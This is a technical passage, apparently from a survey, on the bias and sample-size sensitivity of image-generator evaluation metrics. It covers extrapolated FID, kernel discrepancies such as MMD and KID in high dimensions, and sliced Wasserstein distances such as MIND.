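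The proof covers any class of distributions that includes mixtures of two Gaussians. It still allows an estimator that is unbiased when the embeddings are exactly Gaussian, though Inception embeddings are not. It also allows an estimator with a very small bias, since polynomials can approximate a square root as closely as we like. Chong and Forsyth make this point in defence of their own correction.

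### Extrapolating to unlimited samples

Chong and Forsyth first checked the K/n rule on real networks by plotting FID against 1/n for four GANs: DCGAN, ProGAN, StyleGAN and BigGAN. The points for each model lay close to a straight line, but the slopes differed considerably. The models were trained on different image datasets, so the different slopes don't show that any ranking was wrong. Two independently trained DCGANs with identical architectures gave more direct evidence, because their ranking reversed as n changed. Chong and Forsyth conclude that no comparison at a fixed n is reliable. This one pair shows that such reversals happen in practice, but not how often.

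Their remedy is to extend the straight line to an infinite sample. The evaluator generates 50,000 images, chooses 15 sample sizes evenly spaced from 5,000 to 50,000, and computes FID on a random subset of each size. A least-squares line through the 15 scores, plotted against 1/n, then estimates the score at 1/n = 0, called FID∞. (Spacing the sizes evenly in 1/n works less well because it puts most of them at small n, where the noise is greatest.) In a test, they used 50,000 images to predict the FID of 100,000 very closely. That test covers only a doubling of n, and nobody can check the extrapolation to infinity in the same way.

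They also replaced the random noise that a GAN turns into images with a quasi-random Sobol sequence, whose points fill the space more evenly than independent draws. Over 50 runs at n = 50,000, the better of two versions lowered the standard deviation of FID from 0.058 to 0.044 for DCGAN and from 0.056 to 0.042 for BigGAN, but only from 0.0411 to 0.0404 for ProGAN. With 50 runs, each standard deviation is uncertain by about 10%, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. The average scores barely changed; DCGAN's, for example, fell from 14.61 to 14.58. Sobol points therefore make the extrapolation steadier but remove almost none of the bias on their own. Their theoretical advantage also weakens as the noise vector gets longer.

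The line-fitting is also biased, because FID is only approximately linear in 1/n. When d/n is not small, the curve bends upwards, so a straight line fitted to it is too steep and gives too low a value at 1/n = 0. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with Gaussian data in 5,000 dimensions and a true FID of 5. With 100,000 samples, the ordinary estimate averaged 37.9 and the linear extrapolation averaged −9.1, which is impossible for a squared distance. A quadratic fit gave 6.9 and a cubic fit 4.8. This was a hard test, because the smallest subsets had only as many samples as dimensions.

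Extrapolated scores can rank generators correctly even when the scores themselves are wrong. If we apply the 15-point recipe to the perfect generator and the one that is 1% too narrow, their extrapolated scores average about −1.9 and −1.7. Both are too low by nearly the same amount, so the perfect generator still ranks first. With ordinary FID from the same 50,000 images, the two would be almost tied.

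The method requires n to be well above d. *Uncovering the Generative Landscape of Diffusion Models* (2026) fits the line to FIDs from 200 to 2,000 images and describes the intercept at 1/n = 0 as independent of how many images each generator produced. These sizes are all below d = 2,048, so the estimated covariance matrix is singular and the K/n rule no longer holds. For a perfect generator with identity covariance, a line fitted at those sizes would have an intercept of about 775, higher than the uncorrected score of about 640 at n = 2,000. Real embeddings have most of their variance in fewer directions, so the error should be much smaller, but it may still differ between generators.

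### Corrections that use the shape of the bias

An alternative is to calculate how sampling distorts the eigenvalues and undo the distortion. Tiomoko and Couillet (2019), in *Random Matrix-Improved Estimation of the Wasserstein Distance between two Centered Gaussian Distributions*, do this with random matrix theory, which describes the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries. Their estimator covers the covariance part of FID and assumes that n and d grow together, with n staying larger. When both samples have the same size n, it replaces the trace of the square root with

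$$2n\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\sqrt{\lambda_j}-\sqrt{\xi_j}\right),$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of the product of the two sample covariance matrices, and the $\xi_j$ are the eigenvalues after a small correction: subtracting $\sqrt{\lambda_i\lambda_j}/n$ from each entry (i, j) of the diagonal matrix of the $\lambda_j$.

A test of the corrected estimator used Gaussian data with d = 512, with 1,024 samples from one distribution and 2,048 from the other. The true distance per dimension was 0.0241. The ordinary estimate averaged 0.1953, about eight times the true value, and the corrected estimate averaged 0.0245. Both samples contribute bias here because the evaluator has to estimate both covariance matrices.

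Chen and colleagues propose two newer methods. The first, VALE, extends the extrapolation by fitting a higher-order polynomial in 1/n and giving less weight to small subsets, which are noisier. The second, Relative Taylor Debiasing (RTD), computes a rough covariance matrix from a first batch of samples, then estimates the remaining terms of the expansion one by one. When a term is a product of several sampling errors, RTD computes each factor from a separate batch so that no error is multiplied by itself. The unbiased MMD estimator leaves out self-pairs for the same reason.

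In theory, to reach a fixed error with Gaussian embeddings and a known reference, ordinary FID needs a number of samples proportional to $d^2$, linear extrapolation needs $d^{3/2}$, and RTD needs $d$. Chen and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on RTD by more than a constant factor.

On real images the gains are smaller, and RTD can fail badly. The same team tested seven ImageNet generators, including GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models. Nobody knows the true FIDs, so they used RTD estimates from 300,000 images as a stand-in. With Inception embeddings, the average errors were:

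| | n = 10,000 | n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FID | 3.59 | 0.63 |
| Linear extrapolation (FID∞) | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Quadratic VALE | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| RTD | 101.6 | 0.08 |

Chen and colleagues recommend RTD for 50,000 images and quadratic VALE for 10,000, because at n = 10,000 RTD's first batch is too small to give a stable starting point. Judging RTD against its own estimates could bias the comparison in its favour, but at n = 50,000 it also had the lowest error when they used FID∞ or ordinary FID from 300,000 images as the reference. The straight line alone provides most of the improvement over ordinary FID, removing 94% of the error at n = 10,000 and nearly 80% at n = 50,000.

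### How much the bias matters for current generators

The errors of ordinary FID in that table imply that K is between 31,000 and 36,000 for real Inception embeddings, about a thirtieth of its value in the identity-covariance example. K also varies little among the seven generators. Their errors had a standard deviation of 0.134 at n = 10,000 and 0.027 at n = 50,000, which both correspond to a standard deviation of about 1,350 in K, or roughly 4%. For a typical pair of these generators, the biases would differ by about 0.2 at n = 10,000 and 0.04 at n = 50,000. Bias could reverse their order only if their true FIDs differed by less than that.

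The published scores of these generators fit this estimate. At each image resolution, the published and debiased FIDs rank the generators in the same order, but their values differ considerably. DDO/EDM2-S, a diffusion model that produces 64 × 64 images, has a published FID of 0.97 and a debiased one of 0.33. Some of that difference may come from how each team processed its images, but a bias of about 0.6 at the usual 50,000 samples would explain nearly all of it. As generators improve, bias makes up a larger share of the score, so the ratio between two published FIDs becomes less meaningful.

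*Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026) compares FIDs from 25,000 and 50,000 images for matched combinations of sampling method and number of steps. The rankings were identical at both sample sizes. FID was higher with 25,000 images by 0.66 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The average increase implies a K of about 33,000, close to the estimate for the seven ImageNet generators. Different samplers for the same network probably produce similar variance, which makes this an easy case for ordinary FID. Chong and Forsyth's warning that comparisons at a fixed sample size are never reliable therefore looks too strong for similar generators with clearly separated scores, but it holds when the scores are close or one generator varies much less than the other.

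Comparing scores from different sample sizes is much riskier. Moving one of the seven ImageNet generators from 50,000 images to 10,000 would raise its FID by about 3, which is more than the debiased score of any of them. The same problem arises within a single study when groups differ in size. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) evaluates a generator of medical images separately for each demographic group, and the rarest groups have fewer than 100 images. Cutting larger groups from 600 images to 50 raised a Fréchet distance on embeddings from a radiology network by a median of 29%, although the generator and the data were the same. KID on the same images showed no such rise. Without a correction, the generator would seem to serve rare groups worse just because they have fewer images.

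Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) report in *The FID Lottery* that most papers still give one uncorrected FID from one trained model. They trained 25 copies of SiT-B/2, an image generator, with different random seeds, and scored each copy ten times on 50,000 images. The average FID was 34.74, with a standard deviation of 0.14 (0.4%) between sets of images from the same copy and 0.44 (1.3%) between copies. After they tuned the guidance setting for each run, the average fell to 7.42 and the two standard deviations to 0.027 and 0.050.

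At n = 50,000, the differences in bias among the seven ImageNet generators are about as large as the resampling noise in the tuned SiT scores, and smaller than the effect of retraining. At n = 10,000 they are several times larger, and an evaluator who makes only one correction would gain most by removing them. But FID∞ and RTD only give a more accurate estimate of one trained network's score. If the FIDs of two training methods differ by 1%, retraining with a new seed could reverse their order even with unlimited samples.

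## Why do kernel discrepancies lose sight of differences as dimension grows?

As the dimension grows, MMD's population value can shrink faster than the noise in its estimate. Gretton and colleagues proved that the error of an MMD estimate falls as $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension, and many people concluded that MMD works well in high dimensions. Reddi and colleagues argue that this conclusion confuses estimating the MMD with deciding whether it is zero. Deciding whether it is zero is the harder task for MMD, although estimation is harder for the mean of a Gaussian.

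With n = 1,000 and a Gaussian kernel, the quoted bound puts the estimate of squared MMD within about 0.6 of its population value 95% of the time, for any d. But the generator with a mean error in one coordinate, described earlier, had a squared MMD of only 0.0851 at d = 1 and 0.00135 at d = 100. The actual errors are much smaller than the bound, but the bound doesn't shrink as squared MMD approaches zero, so it can't guarantee that the estimate is precise enough to detect the difference.

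### What counts as the same difference in more dimensions?

How sensitivity changes with d depends on how the difference between the two distributions changes with d. Suppose the reference data follow a standard Gaussian and the generator has the right covariance but the wrong mean, off by 1 when d = 1. In d dimensions, the mean could be off by (1, 0, …, 0) or by (1, 1, …, 1). Reddi and colleagues found both choices, neither of them explained, in earlier experiments. MMD lost sensitivity only slowly as d grew when every coordinate was shifted, but quickly when just one was.

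They propose keeping the KL divergence constant as d grows, and call such differences **fair alternatives**. The KL divergence limits how well any test can separate two distributions with n samples, so holding it fixed keeps the problem equally hard in that sense. For these Gaussians it is half the squared length of the shift, which is 0.5 for (1, 0, …, 0) and d/2 for (1, 1, …, 1). Shifting every coordinate therefore makes the problem easier as d grows, because each new coordinate adds evidence.

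A fair alternative covers the case where the added coordinates contain no errors. But a larger embedding might reveal errors that a smaller one hides, and then MMD could become more sensitive as d grows.

Reddi and colleagues measured sensitivity with a permutation test. They computed the MMD, then shuffled the labels "generated" and "real" many times, recomputing the MMD each time, and declared a difference if the original value exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones. The **power** of the test is the fraction of repeated draws in which it detects a real difference. For a fair mean shift, power fell as d grew at every bandwidth they tried, from 1 to d. It also fell at every bandwidth when one coordinate had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1.

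### How the bandwidth affects the population value

For Gaussians with variance 1 in every coordinate and a mean shift δ, the kernel $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$ gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\sigma^2+2}\left(1+\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-d/2}.$$

The first factor falls as the bandwidth σ grows, and the second falls as σ shrinks. Two samples are typically about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so the median heuristic sets σ² to about 2d. The second factor is then close to $e^{-1/2}\approx0.61$, and squared MMD is about $0.3\,\|\delta\|^2/d$. Squared MMD is largest at σ² = d, where it is only slightly higher, about $0.37\,\|\delta\|^2/d$. Writing the kernel differently changes these constants but not the 1/d.

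A bandwidth that is too small shrinks squared MMD far more than one that is too large. If σ stays at 1, the second factor is $3^{-d/2}$. Even if σ grows as $d^{1/4}$, squared MMD falls roughly as $e^{-\sqrt d}$. If σ grows faster than $\sqrt d$, squared MMD falls only as a power of d.

The median heuristic can choose a bandwidth that is too small. Reddi and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, and used the Laplace kernel $\exp(-\|x-y\|_1/\gamma)$, where $\|x-y\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. With the best bandwidth γ, which is proportional to d, squared MMD again falls as 1/d. But the heuristic takes the median of Euclidean distances, which grow only as $\sqrt d$, and at that bandwidth squared MMD shrinks exponentially in $\sqrt d$. In their simulations, bandwidths of d and d² gave higher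 power. The heuristic fails here because it uses a different distance from the kernel. The median of the summed absolute differences would be proportional to d.

### Signal against noise

A small population value does no harm if the noise is smaller still. When σ² is proportional to d, the distances between samples vary little relative to their average, and the Gaussian kernel is nearly a linear function of the inner product $x^\top y$. Squared MMD is then roughly a constant times $\|\delta\|^2/\sigma^2$, and its noise is the same constant times $\sqrt{8d}/(n\sigma^2)$, where $\sqrt{8d}/n$ is the noise of the unbiased inner-product estimator. The noise therefore falls as $1/(n\sqrt d)$ while the signal falls as 1/d. Their ratio is

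$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}}\approx\frac{n\,\|\delta\|^2}{\sqrt{8d}},$$

so n has to grow as $\sqrt d$ to keep the same sensitivity. The bandwidth cancels.

*Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2015) proves this result for bandwidths well above the median heuristic's choice, and its simulations are consistent with the result at the median bandwidth too. It also shows that MMD detects a mean shift as well as tests designed only for mean shifts. When every coordinate has the same variance and the direction of the shift is unknown, no test can do better in the worst case. The factor of $\sqrt d$ therefore comes from not knowing the direction of the shift, and replacing the kernel would not remove it.

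A variance error in one coordinate is much harder for MMD. As the earlier example showed, the signal falls as 1/d². The noise still falls only as $1/(n\sqrt d)$, so n has to grow as $d^{3/2}$. The table gives the approximate n at which MMD with the median heuristic detects each error 90% of the time, with false alarms 5% of the time:

| Error in one coordinate | d = 100 | d = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
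| Mean off by $\sqrt{0.5}$ | 200 | 780 |
| Standard deviation 2 instead of 1 | 2,600 | 230,000 |

At d = 2,048, a kernel discrepancy needs about 300 times as many samples to detect the variance error as to detect the mean error, although the best possible classifier detects the variance error slightly more easily.

Much of that growth in the required sample size arises because MMD combines several comparisons in one number. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, split the estimate into a part that compares means and a remainder that reflects covariances and higher moments. When the two distributions are equal, the noise in the remainder is only of order 1/(nd). If an evaluator could measure the remainder separately, n would only have to grow in proportion to d, but in MMD the larger noise from comparing means hides the remainder.

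These sample sizes assume that the estimator compares every pair of samples, which takes a number of kernel evaluations proportional to n². A linear-time version needs only a number proportional to n, because it divides the samples into separate small groups and uses each sample once. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2014) prove in *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing* that this version needs n to grow in proportion to d, even for a mean shift. By their formula, detecting the mean error in the table at d = 2,048 would take about 560,000 samples instead of 780. Both versions would then use a little over a million kernel evaluations, so the linear-time version saves no computation for the same sensitivity.

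KID users often make a milder version of this trade-off. Bińkowski and colleagues recommend averaging several estimates from small samples. In their experiments, they averaged 100 estimates, each from 1,000 images drawn from a pool of 25,000. For a nearly perfect generator, that average is almost three times as noisy as a single estimate from all 25,000 images.

### Which moments can MMD detect?

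The variance example has only one wrong coordinate. Yan and Zhang give a more general account based on how fast the total number of samples N (generated plus real) grows relative to d.

They expand the kernel in powers of the difference between a squared distance and its average, both divided by d. Higher powers bring in higher moments, but their contributions shrink faster as d grows. If the means and covariances match, squared MMD is at most of order 1/d². If the first four moments match, it is at most of order 1/d⁴. Comparing these values with noise of order $1/(N\sqrt d)$ gives:

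| If N grows more slowly than | MMD can detect differences in | Threshold at d = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt d$ | means and total variance | 45 |
| $d^{3/2}$ | means and covariances | 93,000 |
| $d^{7/2}$ | the first four moments | 390 billion |

The last column leaves out unknown constants, so it gives only a rough idea of scale. The usual 50,000 generated and 50,000 real images give N = 100,000, which is around where MMD might begin to detect differences in third moments.

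The limits apply even when the two distributions differ in every coordinate. In one simulation, Yan and Zhang compared 50 independent normal variables with 50 independent Poisson variables, all with mean 1 and variance 1. Poisson variables take only whole values, so a single sample is enough to tell the two distributions apart. But MMD's detection rate barely exceeded its false-alarm rate until n approached $50^{3/2}\approx350$.

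Covariance errors become easier to detect when they involve many coordinates. If the means and total variances match, the signal is proportional to $\|\Sigma_P-\Sigma_Q\|^2/d^2$, where the squared norm is the sum of the squared errors in all entries of the covariance matrix. When the number of wrong entries grows in proportion to d, the signal falls as 1/d and n has to grow only as $\sqrt d$, compared with $d^{3/2}$ when the number of wrong entries is fixed. Ramdas and colleagues (2015) also found that MMD could detect covariance differences that a test of means missed.

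The bandwidth matters for a covariance error, unlike for a mean shift. Yan and Zhang show that, for the Gaussian kernel, the signal-to-noise ratio for this error is proportional to 1/σ², and in simulations with d = 800 the power rose as the bandwidth shrank. Halving the median heuristic's bandwidth would cut the 230,000 samples in the earlier table to about 57,000. The result applies only while σ² stays proportional to d, so it doesn't contradict the warning about small bandwidths. The median heuristic is a safe default for mean shifts, but a smaller bandwidth can detect errors in spread better.

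### Why an unbiased estimate can still be insensitive

KID's cubic kernel is a polynomial in $x^\top y/d$, so we can write its population value exactly as a sum over moments:

$$\mathrm{KID}=\frac{3}{d}\|\Delta_1\|^2+\frac{3}{d^2}\|\Delta_2\|^2+\frac{1}{d^3}\|\Delta_3\|^2.$$

Here $\Delta_1$ is the difference between the two means, $\Delta_2$ is the difference between the averages of all products of two coordinates, and $\Delta_3$ is the same difference for products of three coordinates. KID compares skewness, as Bińkowski and colleagues intended, but with a weight of $1/d^3$.

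With a standard Gaussian reference again, if one generated coordinate has a standard deviation of 2, KID is 27/d² and its noise is about $8.5/(n\sqrt d)$. At d = 2,048, detecting this error 90% of the time takes about 85,000 samples, fewer than with the median-heuristic kernel but still more than most evaluations use. If the coordinate has the right mean and variance but a third moment of 1, KID is 1/d³, and the same detection rate takes nearly five billion samples. Inception embeddings do not have mean zero, which changes the weights in these examples but not the powers of d.

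Chen tested KID's sensitivity directly. With d = 100 and n = 100, its power stayed below 0.25 even when the samples were 25% too close to their mean in every direction. (For independent Gaussian coordinates, the formula above predicts about 0.2.) Chen also altered real Inception embeddings, reduced to 128 dimensions, and checked how often KID gave a severe error a worse score than a mild one at n = 200:

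| Type of error | Correct order |
|---|---|
| Shifted mean | 100% |
| Too little spread | 64% |
| Skewness | 61% |
| Kurtosis (heaviness of the tails) | 48% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For skewness and kurtosis, Chen restored the mean and covariance after each change, so the error appeared only in higher moments.

KID is unbiased in all these cases. Bińkowski and colleagues demonstrated this by comparing CIFAR-10's training images with its test images. At n = 2,000 the KID estimates were essentially zero, as they should be, while FID was still far above zero. But because both sets contain real images, a metric that was always zero would pass too, so the comparison doesn't show how well KID detects a flawed generator.

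Removing the bias also barely improves sensitivity. Reddi and colleagues saw no perceivable difference in power between the biased and unbiased versions of MMD. At a given n, the self-pairs in the biased version add nearly the same amount to every score. Subtracting that amount corrects the average score but barely changes the gap between two scores or the noise around each.

The same distinction applies to MMD on CLIP embeddings, often called CMMD, which Nishankar and colleagues describe as unbiased and sample-efficient. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) gives the usual recipe: a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 10, and a score multiplied by 1,000. If the embeddings are first scaled to length one, as is common with CLIP, no two can be more than 2 apart. The kernel then only varies between 0.98 and 1, and we can write it as

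$$e^{-\|x-y\|^2/200}=e^{-0.01}\left(1+\frac{x^\top y}{100}+\frac{(x^\top y)^2}{20{,}000}+\dots\right).$$

The term that compares means has 200 times the weight of the term that compares second moments. This MMD is zero only for identical distributions, but in practice it is close to ten times the squared distance between the mean embeddings. It should detect a shifted mean efficiently. If a generator has the right mean but too little variety, the signal comes from terms with very small weights, while most of the noise still comes from comparing means.

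### Low effective dimension and better kernels

These results may be too pessimistic for real embeddings. Yan and Zhang assume that as d grows, the total variance grows in proportion to d while the variance in any single direction stays bounded. That rules out embeddings in which a few directions hold most of the variance. For a general covariance matrix, Ramdas and colleagues (2015) replace d in the noise formula with $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^2)$. If the variance is spread evenly over r directions and the mean shift, measured in standard deviations, lies along one of them, the signal-to-noise ratio then depends on r instead of d. An embedding of 2,048 numbers with nearly all its variance in 50 directions would then behave as if d were about 50.

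Concentrated variance makes errors easier to detect only in the directions that vary most, and it makes some other errors harder to detect. If another direction has a tenth of the standard deviation, a shift of one standard deviation there has the same KL divergence as one in a high-variance direction, but its squared length is 100 times smaller. The noise is the same, so MMD would need about 100 times as many samples to detect the shift.

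Another remedy is to learn the embedding. Bińkowski and colleagues would not expect MMD to work well on raw pixels, but they argue that it can separate real from generated images well once a suitably trained network has mapped them to a simpler distribution. In the GANs they study, training adjusts the network's features to maximize the MMD between real and generated images.

Learning the features, however, reintroduces bias. For a fixed network, the unbiased estimator is correct on average. But if the intended distance is the largest MMD that any network of the given type could achieve, a network trained on a finite sample will usually achieve less, so the average score on fresh samples will be too low. This bias shrinks as training improves and can differ between generators. An evaluator could avoid it by fixing one network in advance for all generators, but that network might miss errors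 it was not trained to detect.

Chen combines several measures of similarity without training a network. The test uses Gaussian kernels at the median bandwidth and at 0.175 times the median, together with a graph that ranks each data point's neighbours. For each measure, it computes a weighted sum and a difference of the similarities within the real sample and within the generated sample. For a Gaussian kernel, the weighted sum is equivalent to MMD. A change in spread largely cancels out in the sum but remains in the difference.

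Chen then ran the test with only the sums or only the differences, on 128-dimensional embeddings with n = 200. For a mean shift, the test's power was 0.85 with the sums and 0.06 with the differences. For a change in spread, it was 0.07 with the sums, 0.84 with the differences and 0.75 with both. The pairwise similarities therefore contained strong evidence of the change in spread, but adding them up as MMD does removed nearly all of it. The combined score measures the strength of the evidence at a given n, not a fixed distance between distributions, so Chen compares scores only when the sample size, embedding and reference data are the same.

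## What do sliced distances gain and lose in high dimensions?

Slicing replaces a distance that is impractical to estimate in 2,048 dimensions with one that can be estimated well from a few thousand samples. But the sliced distance gives very little weight to errors that affect only a few directions or only the correlations between coordinates. Searching for the directions along which the distributions differ most can detect some of these errors, but it requires more samples.

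### Convergence rates

Exact matching fails in high dimensions because samples lie far apart. Two independent draws from a standard Gaussian with d = 2,048 have an average squared distance of 4,096. For a typical draw, the closest of 50,000 other draws is still at a squared distance of about 3,600. With 50,000 samples on each side, the estimated squared Wasserstein distance for a perfect generator would therefore be at least about 3,600 instead of 0.

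A better estimator would not help much. *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model* (Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2019) proves that every estimator has an error of at least order $(n\log n)^{-1/d}$ on some pair of distributions. Estimation can be easier on simpler data, and *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) shows that the rate for a single distribution can change radically as n grows. But the data would have to be very simple for this to make much difference. *Understanding Learning with Sliced-Wasserstein Requires Rethinking Informative Slices* (Tran, Bai and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that ImageNet photographs vary along fewer than 50 dimensions. At a rate of $n^{-1/50}$, halving the error would still take about $10^{15}$ times as many samples.

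The sliced distance avoids this because each slice is one-dimensional, and averaging over slices can't make the rate worse. Nadjahi, Durmus and colleagues (2020) prove in *Statistical and Topological Properties of Sliced Probability Divergences* that any bound on the expected error in one dimension also holds for the sliced version in d dimensions. For the sliced Wasserstein-2 distance (before squaring), the error falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$ if both distributions have finite moments of some order above four. With heavier tails, the guaranteed rate is slower. The constant multiplying the rate can still grow with d because it depends on the moments of the whole vector.

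The same team also showed that the bias of the plain Wasserstein distance can produce a wrong ranking in only ten dimensions. They compared 1,000 draws from a Gaussian of variance 4 with draws from Gaussians with a range of variances, including 4. The sliced distance was smallest at the correct variance, but the plain distance was smallest at a different variance, so it ranked an incorrect generator above a perfect one.

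The worst-case rate, $n^{-1/4}$, arises when the projected data have gaps. Suppose half the data lie in each of two separate clusters. By chance, one sample will have slightly more points in the left cluster than the other. This surplus is a fraction of order $1/\sqrt n$ of the sample, and matching has to move it across the gap. The squared distance then falls only as $1/\sqrt n$, and its square root as $n^{-1/4}$.

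Manole, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2019), in *Minimax Confidence Intervals for the Sliced Wasserstein Distance*, prove a faster rate of $n^{-1/2}$ for a version of the distance that ignores a small fraction of extreme values. The rate holds when the projections are regular enough, which rules out gaps, or when the two distributions are at least a fixed distance apart. Without the trimming, the rate for Gaussians is slightly slower. Nietert, Sadhu and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances*, give a bound for Gaussians and other log-concave distributions of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ times the largest standard deviation in any direction. If that standard deviation stays fixed, the bound doesn't grow with $d$.

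### What an average slice misses

A mean shift of squared length s adds only s/d to the squared distance averaged over slices, as with generator A earlier. At d = 2,048, about 98% of random directions are within three degrees of perpendicular to the shift, so nearly every slice captures almost none of it.

Multiplying by d restores the scale, but it multiplies the bias and noise too. For a shift with s = 0.5, variance 1 in every coordinate and n = 1,000, the values with unlimited projections are:

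| | Average slice | Average slice × d |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the shift | 0.00024 | 0.50 |
| Noise | 0.00006 | 0.13 |
| Bias | 0.0063 | 13 |

The bias is much larger than the contribution of the shift, but it is the same for every generator with the right variances, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The noise comes almost entirely from the sample means. Their part of the score, averaged over all directions and multiplied by d, is exactly $\|\bar x-\bar y\|^2$, whose noise is $\sqrt{8d}/n$. The sliced distance is therefore about as sensitive to a mean shift as MMD, and needs roughly the same 780 samples to detect this one. To detect that one coordinate has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the sliced distance needs about 110,000 samples, while KID needs 85,000 and MMD with the median heuristic needs 230,000.

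Tran and colleagues argue that the dilution is mostly harmless. If both distributions lie entirely within the same k-dimensional subspace, they prove that

$$SW_2^2\ \text{in } d \text{ dimensions}=\frac{k}{d}\;SW_2^2\ \text{in the subspace}.$$

With k = 50 and d = 2,048, every score shrinks to 2.4% of its value in the subspace, but bias and noise shrink by the same factor, so rankings and sensitivity don't change. In training, a higher learning rate makes up for the smaller scale. Tran and colleagues tested this by moving points towards a knot-shaped target on a plane in 100-dimensional space. With 50 random directions and a tuned learning rate, the ordinary sliced distance ended with an error of 0.0004, compared with 0.0303 for a variant that uses only the most revealing direction.

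This argument requires that the data not vary in the other d − k directions. In generator A, the 2,047 correct coordinates do vary from sample to sample, which adds noise but no signal. Real embeddings often have most of their variance in a few directions, so they fall between these two cases.

Manole and colleagues note that in d dimensions the squared sliced distance is at most 1/d of the squared Wasserstein distance, but can be far smaller. *Nearly sharp comparison results for sliced and max-sliced Wasserstein distances* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, the sliced distance becomes exponentially coarser than the Wasserstein distance as the dimension grows. Two distributions can therefore be far apart and still look nearly identical in the average slice.

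### More samples or more projections?

An evaluator chooses both n, the number of samples, and M, the number of random directions. More directions cannot make up for too few samples, because every direction reuses the same samples. As M grows, the score approaches the sliced distance between the two finite samples, not the distance between the distributions they were drawn from.

For a perfect generator with 2,048 independent coordinates of variance 1, the sliced distance multiplied by d has a population value of 0.

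| | Average score | Noise from the samples | Extra noise, M = 100 | Extra noise, M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1,000 | 13 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| n = 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.013 | 0.074 | 0.024 |

The average score doesn't depend on M. Using a million directions at n = 1,000 would remove nearly all the extra noise but leave the score at 13.

The extra noise from using M random projections falls as $1/\sqrt M$, as Nadjahi and colleagues confirmed with two sets of 500 Gaussian samples. For log-concave distributions, Nietert and colleagues prove that this noise is at most of order $1/\sqrt{Md}$, so it shrinks as the dimension d grows, if the mean shift and the largest variance stay bounded. However, the contribution of a sparse error shrinks at least as fast as $1/d$, so the noise does not become smaller relative to that contribution.

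The number of directions needed depends on the kind of error in the model. With unlimited samples, a mean shift in one coordinate contributes an amount proportional to $u_1^2$ to each slice, where $u_1$ is the slice direction's component along that coordinate. Averaging over M random directions estimates this contribution with a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/M}$, which is 45% for M = 10, 14% for M = 100 and 4% for M = 1,000. A variance error in one coordinate contributes an amount proportional to $u_1^4$, so a few directions with unusually large $|u_1|$ supply most of the average, and the median contribution is only about 7% of the mean. The relative error is then about 100% for M = 10 and 33% for M = 100, and a small set of directions will usually understate the variance error.

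With finite samples, the extra noise from the projections also has to be small compared with the noise from the samples. If the variance is spread evenly over r directions, the two are about equal when M is close to r. This is why even 1,000 projections add more noise than the samples do in the table, where r = 2,048. If r were 50, 1,000 projections would be plenty. Berthet and colleagues found that on Inception embeddings, M = 100 performed almost as well as M = 1,000, while M = 10 was substantially worse. This is consistent with most of the embedding's variance being in a few directions.

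### The Monge Inception Distance

Berthet and colleagues define MIND as the squared sliced distance between Inception embeddings, multiplied by three times the embedding dimension, or 6,144. They recommend 5,000 samples and between 100 and 1,000 projection directions.

The factor d offsets the dilution. In a test of whether the scale should grow with d, MIND kept a regular relationship with FID when the Inception embeddings were cut to fewer coordinates. The factor 3 was chosen empirically to match FID late in the training of one diffusion model on 64 × 64 ImageNet images. For a pure mean shift, scaling by d alone would exactly equal FID, so MIND is three times as large. For errors in a few variances or correlations, MIND can be much smaller than FID.

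MIND has far less bias than FID when the variance is spread over many directions. For a perfect generator with Gaussian embeddings, total variance T and n samples from each side, the sliced distance multiplied by d has a bias of about 7T/n at typical sample sizes, regardless of how many directions share the variance. Under the same conditions, FID's bias is about T(r + 5)/(2n) if r directions share the variance equally. That is more than 100 times the bias of the sliced distance when r = 2,048, but only about four times when r = 50, so MIND's advantage on real embeddings may be much smaller than a comparison of d with d² suggests.

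Less bias also means fewer ranking reversals. In the earlier example, FID gave a better score to the generator that was 1% too narrow until n reached about 51,000, and that threshold grows in proportion to d. For the sliced distance, the threshold is about n = 300 in any dimension.

### Why the covariance matrix is the costly part

Berthet and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of FID. The mean-only version keeps just the first term, $\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|^2$. The sliced version projects the embeddings onto random directions, computes a one-dimensional FID for each, and averages:

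$$\sigma\mathrm{FID}=\mathbb{E}_u\left[\left(u^\top\mu_P-u^\top\mu_Q\right)^2+\left(\sigma_{u,P}-\sigma_{u,Q}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\sigma_{u,P}$ is the standard deviation of the generator's embeddings along u.

Both versions needed far fewer samples than FID to put training checkpoints in the right order, and the sliced version did about as well as MIND. Since sliced FID still compares means and spreads, the large sample requirement must come from comparing the full covariance matrices. The biases for a perfect generator with 2,048 independent coordinates lead to the same conclusion. With n = 50,000 on each side and the sliced scores multiplied by d, they are approximately:

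| Metric | Bias |
|---|---|
| Mean-only FID | 0.08 |
| Sliced FID × d | 0.12 |
| Squared sliced Wasserstein distance × d | 0.29 |
| FID | 42 |

Switching from FID to a sliced distance gives correlations about a thousandth of the weight, including both the accidental correlations behind FID's bias and real ones. Suppose a generator has the right means and variances, but its 2,048 coordinates form 1,024 pairs with a correlation of 0.5 that should be 0. Its FID is about 140, while its squared sliced distance multiplied by d is only 0.125. A mean shift of squared length 0.125 would get the same sliced score, but its FID would also be 0.125.

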